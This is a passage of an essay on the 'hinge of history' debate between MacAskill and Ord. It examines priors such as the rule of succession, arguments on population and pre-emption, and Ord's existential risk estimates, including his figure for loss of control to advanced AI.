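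Davidson began with the rule of succession, counting each year since AI research started in 1956 as a trial, and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. He thought this absurd for such an ambitious project, and he pointed out that a prior that is too optimistic at the start is still too optimistic after updating. So he set the first-trial probability by looking at comparable technologies. His central choice was 1 in 300, which lowers the estimate for 2036 to 4%. His overall estimate was 8%, a weighted average of several priors that also took researchers and computing power into account. He updated those weights on the failure to build AGI so far, as MacAskill had recommended to Ord.

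If the chance of an event in the first period is 1/N, the chance after n periods without one is 1/(N + n/v), where v is the number of "virtual successes", the imagined past events built into the prior. The rule of succession has N = 2 and v = 1, and the Jeffreys prior has N = 2 and v = ½. The table applies this formula to Ord's 2,000 centuries.

| Starting prior | Chance of 2,000 quiet centuries | Chance of an event in the next one |
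|---|---|---|
| Rule of succession | 1 in 2,001 | 1 in 2,002 |
| Jeffreys prior | 1 in 79 | 1 in 4,002 |
| First-trial probability of 1 in 2,001 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4,001 |
| First-trial probability of about 1 in a million | 99.8% | about 1 in a million |

Cutting the first-trial probability from 1 in 2 to 1 in 2,001 makes it unsurprising that no pivotal event has happened yet, but it only halves the estimate for this century. The estimate also halves if we count by lives. If there was a 1/2 chance of a pivotal event during the 117.5 billion lives so far, the chance for the next century is about 1 in 20, compared with 1 in 10 under the rule of succession. Counting by centuries, if we add this intermediate prior to the mixture with equal initial weight on all three priors, the estimate for the next century rises from 1 in 800,000 to about 1 in 12,000. So the lack of a pivotal event so far is strong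 evidence against starting with the rule of succession, but only weak evidence against a moderate hazard rate.

The formula also shows that Ord's answer about overlapping hypotheses requires splitting the virtual success among the specific hypotheses. Suppose lock-in has a first-trial probability of 1 in 2,000, split evenly among four kinds of values at 1 in 8,000 each. After 2,000 centuries without lock-in, the general event has a 1 in 4,000 chance, but each kind has a 1 in 10,000 chance, which adds up to 1 in 2,500. If each kind gets only a quarter of the virtual success, its chance is 1 in 16,000, and the four add up to the correct 1 in 4,000.

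Davidson found that the start date matters much less with a realistic first-trial probability. In a discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he added that the way we divide time stops affecting the rule of succession only once the rule makes it very likely that the event has already happened. Ord's 1 in 2,000 is stable because his prior makes it very likely that the event has already happened, which is also why a past without the event is surprising.

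### How fast the prior has to fall

In his second comment, Ord separated two versions of his argument. The weak version is that the prior should fall over time, so MacAskill can't get such an extreme conclusion from the prior alone. The strong version is that it should fall as 1/n², as in the rule of succession. Ord said he meant the strong version mostly as an illustration. MacAskill accepted that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but he thought Ord's model went too far. Ord wasn't sure how to settle the remaining question of whether the prior falls fast enough to undermine MacAskill's argument. He said that until someone settles it, neither MacAskill's conclusion nor its opposite follows.

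Suppose the prior declines more slowly, so that the chance that the nth century is the most influential is proportional to 1/n, and history can't last more than a million centuries. The chances can then add up to 1, as they must if exactly one century is the most influential. There is a 43% chance that this century comes after the first 2,000, so it wouldn't be surprising if it hadn't happened yet. If it does come later, the chance that it is the next century is about 1 in 12,000, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 raises that only to 0.8%. But if we count by lives instead of centuries, with a limit of a trillion trillion people, the chance is about 1 in 300, and the same evidence raises it to 25%. This slower decline is therefore enough to make the hinge of history a serious possibility, but only for someone who counts by lives and isn't persuaded by MacAskill's point that crowded centuries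 are harder to influence.

### The 2022 chapter and Mogensen's reply

MacAskill's chapter keeps the base-rate argument but covers this exchange only in a footnote, which omits Ord's answers. In it, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal "a red herring", because reasons for expecting early people to be influential are evidence and don't belong in a fundamental prior. He repeats his complaints about the starting point, overlapping hypotheses and superlatives, and adds that on Ord's account the most influential people very probably lived in the past. He also describes Ord as modelling the chance that we are among the most influential people, although Ord had explained that his prior was for events.

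MacAskill treats pre-emption separately in the same footnote. He uses a model by the economist Philip Trammell of when philanthropists should spend their money. In that model, the risk that extinction or lock-in comes first counts as a reason to discount the future, not as a reason to call the present more influential. So someone who follows MacAskill's definition still has to consider Ord's point when deciding whether to save, even if it doesn't affect the prior.

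Mogensen also noticed that self-sampling counts against MacAskill's belief that we are more influential than anyone before us. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill overcomes that prior with informal arguments about how much more we know than people in the past. If informal arguments can overcome a prior that low, it is hard to see why the arguments for the time of perils or value lock-in should count for little more than a single trial that barely reaches statistical significance.

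The chapter also considers the more modest claim that we are among the most influential people of the next thousand years. This may be the only claim we need to assess, since we can't send money to people a million years from now. MacAskill grants that it is much more plausible, but he still thinks it unlikely before we look at the evidence. That is true if we rank individuals, but someone deciding when to spend is comparing times, and a uniform prior over ten centuries gives ours a 1 in 10 chance. Evidence with a Bayes factor of only 3 would raise that to 25%. For this decision, the choice of prior matters far less than whether influence is likely to rise or fall over the next few centuries.

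## Whether early periods matter more, and the case made in The Precipice

One reason to expect influence to fall over time is that more and more people will share it. Carl Shulman, who advises donors on existential risk, made this argument in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. Ord also used population, but he counted lives to show that the coming century is a large share of human history, which makes a pivotal event in it more likely. Shulman's argument is about how much one person, or one unit of resources, can affect such an event.

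Under Ord's method, a pivotal event is roughly ten times as likely in a century with ten times as many people, but each person has about a tenth of the influence over it, so each person's expected influence stays about the same. Our century could therefore be a likely one for a pivotal event without people today having more expected influence than people in less populous centuries.

Shulman gets a stronger result because he ties the chance of lock-in mainly to technology rather than population. Suppose humanity settles the solar system and, much later, other galaxies, when there are a billion times as many people. Even if lock-in is a thousand times more likely in the later era, each person in the earlier era has a million times as much expected influence as each person in the later one.

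Shulman also argued from pre-emption. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that humanity either dies out or settles into a permanent state, it will almost certainly have done one or the other within a million years. People in the far future will therefore probably have nothing left to decide. He concluded that population and pre-emption both strongly favour early eras, as long as an era offers some chance to affect lock-in and contains people who want to. These arguments don't single out the present, and Shulman thought 1960 might have been a much better time to work directly on long-run risks because the field was less crowded.

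MacAskill replied that he should have included these arguments in his post. He said that influentialness rises with the availability and importance of pivotal moments that people can affect and with how well they know how to affect them, and falls with population, how much others spend on the long term, and the chance that an earlier event has already settled the long-run future. If people know nothing about how to improve the long-run future, their influentialness is zero however few of them there are. For example, we might do no better than chance until we have computers the size of solar systems, in which case the most influential people would live in an enormous civilisation.

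Shulman answered that he was talking about expected influence. A random lottery ticket may turn out to be worth millions, but that doesn't make it a good investment. MacAskill's example also works only if our present knowledge is almost worthless. If it is merely poor, people in a population a billion times larger would have to use resources a billion times better than we do. But Shulman's argument is less useful to a donor choosing between now and the year 2200, when the population probably won't be very different.

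A small population isn't enough on its own either. One commenter wondered whether the most influential people lived in prehistoric bottlenecks, such as a group of perhaps 70 who may have first settled North America. Any one of them might have determined whether the group survived. But the commenter added that a longtermist among them would have helped to hunt bison, like everyone else.

### Whether later people will know better

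MacAskill's other main argument doesn't depend on a prior. He thinks influentialness has been rising, mostly because knowledge has grown, and that we should expect the rise to continue. If so, people in the future could do more with our resources than we can.

In his chapter, MacAskill describes an educated European in 1600 who believed that witches could summon storms and that mice came from piles of straw. This person would have thought slavery natural and could have done nothing about an asteroid or a supervolcano. We would surely prefer that they had passed their money on to us. MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of people in 1920 and 1970. Nobody had described nuclear winter before the 1980s, and population ethics, the study of how to value the existence of future people, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book.

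The argument assumes that later people will share our values or have better ones. A Victorian who wanted a future with Victorian values had good reason to act right away. MacAskill accepts this, but he leans towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths to discover, so he expects later generations to understand better what is worth aiming for.

MacAskill's post said that even in 1990 people were not yet aware of the risks from AI, but Shulman pointed out that Alan Turing and other computing pioneers had discussed the possibility of disaster. People had also worried about engineered plagues since the early 20th century. MacAskill conceded that his claim was "at least too strong, and probably just wrong", and his chapter says that people in 1920 and 1970 could have known about such risks.

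Shulman's more important reply was that knowledge can grow while influence falls. The eradication of smallpox did far more good for its cost than most global health work does now, partly because the field is more crowded today. Founding a field such as AI safety achieves more per person than making it 1% bigger later. If everyone had good values and knew how to improve the future, one more altruist would add very little. Shulman thought that someone in 1600 could have helped to build institutions such as science. MacAskill doubted that anyone then could have known this was a good way to influence the far future, and Shulman replied that only a small circle of people hold longtermist views today, too.

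MacAskill agreed that the small number of people who now care about the long-run future is a good sign for our own influence. But this could also favour saving money for later. If effective altruism has died out in 150 years, anyone who has kept money until then will have better knowledge and very little competition.

Pre-emption also limits the inductive argument. MacAskill imagines that you have a 60% chance of spending your resources well and a future person has an 80% chance, in which case you should pass them on. But this is better only if the chance that the person still has a future to influence is above 75%, because 80% of 75% is 60%. If there is a 1 in 6 risk of catastrophe each century, that chance is 83% after one century and 69% after two. Waiting one century would be worthwhile, but waiting two would not, unless the resources had grown enough to make up the difference.

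Another commenter called reducing extinction risk "the mother of all punting strategies" because it leaves every later decision to future generations. If they will be wiser than we are, we have a reason to make sure they exist.

### The surprise of being early

In 2020 another critic on the forum argued that MacAskill should be surprised by how early we live rather than by how influential our time might be. If humanity has an enormous future, our being among the first hundred billion or so people is already extremely improbable. If about a tenth of those people are alive now, being in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being this early. Early times are also quite plausibly influential, because a civilisation on one planet can die out, while one spread across the universe may have parts too far apart for any single disaster to reach them all.

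The critic concluded that someone who refuses to believe we are in an exceptional position should doubt that we are early, and should think instead that either the future is short or we are living in a simulation of an early period. MacAskill also discusses simulations in his post, because future people might be especially keen to simulate the most influential time. But he was reluctant to give this idea much weight and preferred the duller explanation that some of the arguments for the hypothesis are weak.

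The critic also noticed a problem for the case for saving. If money can grow for centuries, people who live early can have enormous influence by investing it. So if it is too improbable that we are exceptionally influential, it is also too improbable that we can achieve so much by investing. MacAskill's definition avoids the contradiction because it counts only direct spending. But if he accepts that we can have great influence through saving, he can't dismiss great influence through direct spending merely because it would make us exceptional.

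MacAskill replies to the argument that early people are more influential because they have more future lives to affect. He points out that the first person ever to live has only twice as many people ahead of her as the median person. This is true, but it doesn't answer Shulman or the critic, who argue that early people have more influence over whether those lives exist and what they are like.

### The case in *The Precipice*

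Six months after the exchange, Ord (2020) argued in *The Precipice* that we live in the most important era of human history, basing his case on history and on particular risks. He calls our period the Precipice and dates it from the first atomic explosion, when the threats humanity poses to itself first exceeded the natural ones. Our power has grown quickly since then, while our wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". He puts the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at 10% to 50%, but adds that such a war might well not have ended humanity.

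Ord estimates that the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse was about 1 in 100 in the 20th century, and that existential risk this century is about 1 in 6. In a March 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained the largest part of this figure, the risk from AI. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that we develop AI more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that we lose control of our future if we do, which gives a 10% risk.

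The 1 in 6 is a judgement based on the evidence, not a prior. Ord calls it his estimate "given everything I know" and says it is open to revision. He didn't get it from the rule of succession, which is not much use here. When the interviewers asked whether our long survival tells us much about the risk of civilisation collapsing for good, he said that counting from the first cities gives a risk of about 2% a century, while counting from the industrial revolution gives about 50%.

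The evidence needed to accept this estimate depends on the prior. If we treat existential catastrophe as the pivotal event, raising Ord's prior of 1 in 20 to 1 in 6 takes a Bayes factor of only about 4, while raising MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000 to the same figure takes about 20,000. So someone with Ord's prior could accept the estimate on modest evidence, but someone with MacAskill's would reject it even if the book's arguments were as strong as evidence conventionally called decisive.

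Ord thinks this period must be short because humanity couldn't survive such a high risk for long. If the risk stays at 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving is 40% over five centuries, 16% over ten and less than 3% over twenty. He also expects the risk to rise if our wisdom doesn't catch up with our power. So within a few centuries we either reduce the risk or destroy ourselves. Ord thinks we will probably survive, but that doesn't follow from this calculation.

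What we do now could matter so much later because an existential catastrophe is irreversible. Ord counts extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes. We can't learn to avoid them by trial and error. In the interview, he defined humanity's potential as the set of all futures we could ever create. That set can only shrink, so if one generation loses the best futures, later generations can't get them back.

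Ord used the same idea to argue that the pivotal event hasn't happened yet, because he thinks both very good and very bad futures are still possible. His interviewer Arden Koehler objected that earlier events might already have ruled out most of the possibilities. Ord suggested adjusting his prior to reflect how little power early humans had over the future, so that the chance of a pivotal event starts low, rises and then falls. This would make it less surprising that no pivotal event has happened yet, but he worried that it "sounds a little bit like I'm rigging it".

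### What the time of perils needs

MacAskill explains in his chapter that a high risk this century supports the hinge of history hypothesis only if the risk later falls and we are unusually able to reduce it now.

Ord discussed the first condition in the interview, using a simple model in which the risk is the same every century. If it is 1%, humanity lasts 100 centuries on average, and if it is 50%, humanity lasts two. Eliminating this century's risk removes 50 times as much risk in the second case but saves a future only a fiftieth as long, so the expected gain is one century either way. Ord said that this makes reducing the risk important but not overwhelmingly so.

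The result changes if the risk later falls. The table shows how many centuries we would gain on average by removing a risk of 1 in 6 this century.

| Risk per century after this one | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1 in 6 | 1 century |
| Stays at 1 in 6 for ten more centuries, then falls to 1 in 10,000 | about 270 centuries |
| Falls to 1 in 10,000 at once | about 1,700 centuries |

So the great importance of our time depends much more on how safe later centuries will be than on the exact risk in this one. It also depends on how soon they become safe.

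Anyone who expects a very long future must expect the risk to fall. For civilisation to have even a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, as MacAskill assumed in his post, a constant risk could be no higher than about 1 in a billion per century. If the risk is now 0.1% per century, it would have to fall about a millionfold to reach that level. This doesn't show that the risk will fall, because we may not have a long future.

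Ord hopes that humanity will reach what he calls existential security, with the wisdom and institutions to keep risk low permanently. He thinks this could happen within the next few centuries. It couldn't have happened five centuries ago, because the world was too divided for global institutions. But he thinks our wisdom has hardly grown even as our power has increased, so recent history gives little reason to expect this change.

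Parfit's reason was that we would spread to other planets. MacAskill replies that this would protect us mainly from disasters such as asteroid impacts, which have about a 1 in 100 million chance of happening each year. AI accounts for almost two-thirds of the total risk Ord estimates, and a hostile superintelligence could probably reach a second planet. MacAskill adds that we may stay mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years.

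The second condition is about what we can do. Ord argues that people can reduce the greatest risks because people cause them. He also thinks governments neglect these risks. Britain has about 1% of the world's population, so when it reduces the risk, it gets only about 1% of the benefit to people alive today, and future generations can't contribute at all. MacAskill had argued that governments would work hard to prevent a disaster that almost nobody wants. Ord grants that this helps, but points to how long countries have argued about who should act first on climate change.

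Ord's 1 in 6 estimate already assumes that humanity will make serious efforts to reduce the risk. If we carry on as usual, he thinks the risk is about twice as high. This suggests that our collective choices matter a great deal. But influentialness depends on how much one more unit of resources can do, which could be little even if the total effect is large.

MacAskill also considers more general signs that our time is unusual. Civilisation is still small, so a given amount of resources is a large share of the total, and almost anyone can communicate with anyone else instantly. He thinks these facts should raise our confidence in the hypothesis considerably.

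MacAskill finds the argument from economic growth even stronger. The world economy has been growing by about 3.5% a year. Growth this fast can't last, because even at 2% a year, in 10,000 years the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If there is at least a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within this 10,000-year period. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that 10% gives our century only 0.1%, or 1% if fast growth lasts ten centuries. He adds that rapid change makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which could reduce the influence of people who care about the far future.

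But the probability need not be spread evenly. A commenter on his original post pointed out that growth has sped up by three or four orders of magnitude over human history. If it sped up by another order of magnitude, a single century would see more growth than all of history so far. The commenter gave this more than a 10% chance in the next century. If that is right, and if decisive inventions come with fast growth, this century should get much more of the probability than the average century among the next hundred.

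### Where Ord and MacAskill stand now

Ord told 80,000 Hours that he and MacAskill were not so far apart, and that the main difference was still the prior. He also said his book makes a narrower case than the hinge of history hypothesis. It argues that our time is extremely important because of the level of existential risk, not that it is the most influential time ever.

In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) found that climate risk had fallen, but the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He also found that many more people were aware of the dangers of advanced AI, and that governments had begun to put more emphasis on regulating it. On Shulman's argument, this growing concern makes each additional person less influential, even if the danger is greater.

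MacAskill became more sceptical at first. By the January 2020 interview with Wiblin and Harris, he had lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction over the next century, and AI stood out less to him as a pivotal technology. In his later chapter, he accepted that influence could well peak in the next few millennia, but argued that the peak probably still lies ahead because knowledge will keep growing.

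By 2025, when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, MacAskill had moved towards the view that the present is unusually influential. He changed his mind because of evidence about AI and about which kind of reasoning works, rather than because he had adopted Ord's prior. His new argument, that investment in AI can grow this fast only once, resembles his chapter's argument from growth, but it applies to the next five or ten years instead of the next few thousand. That makes this period unusual, but it doesn't yet show that a unit of resources does more good now than it will at any later time.
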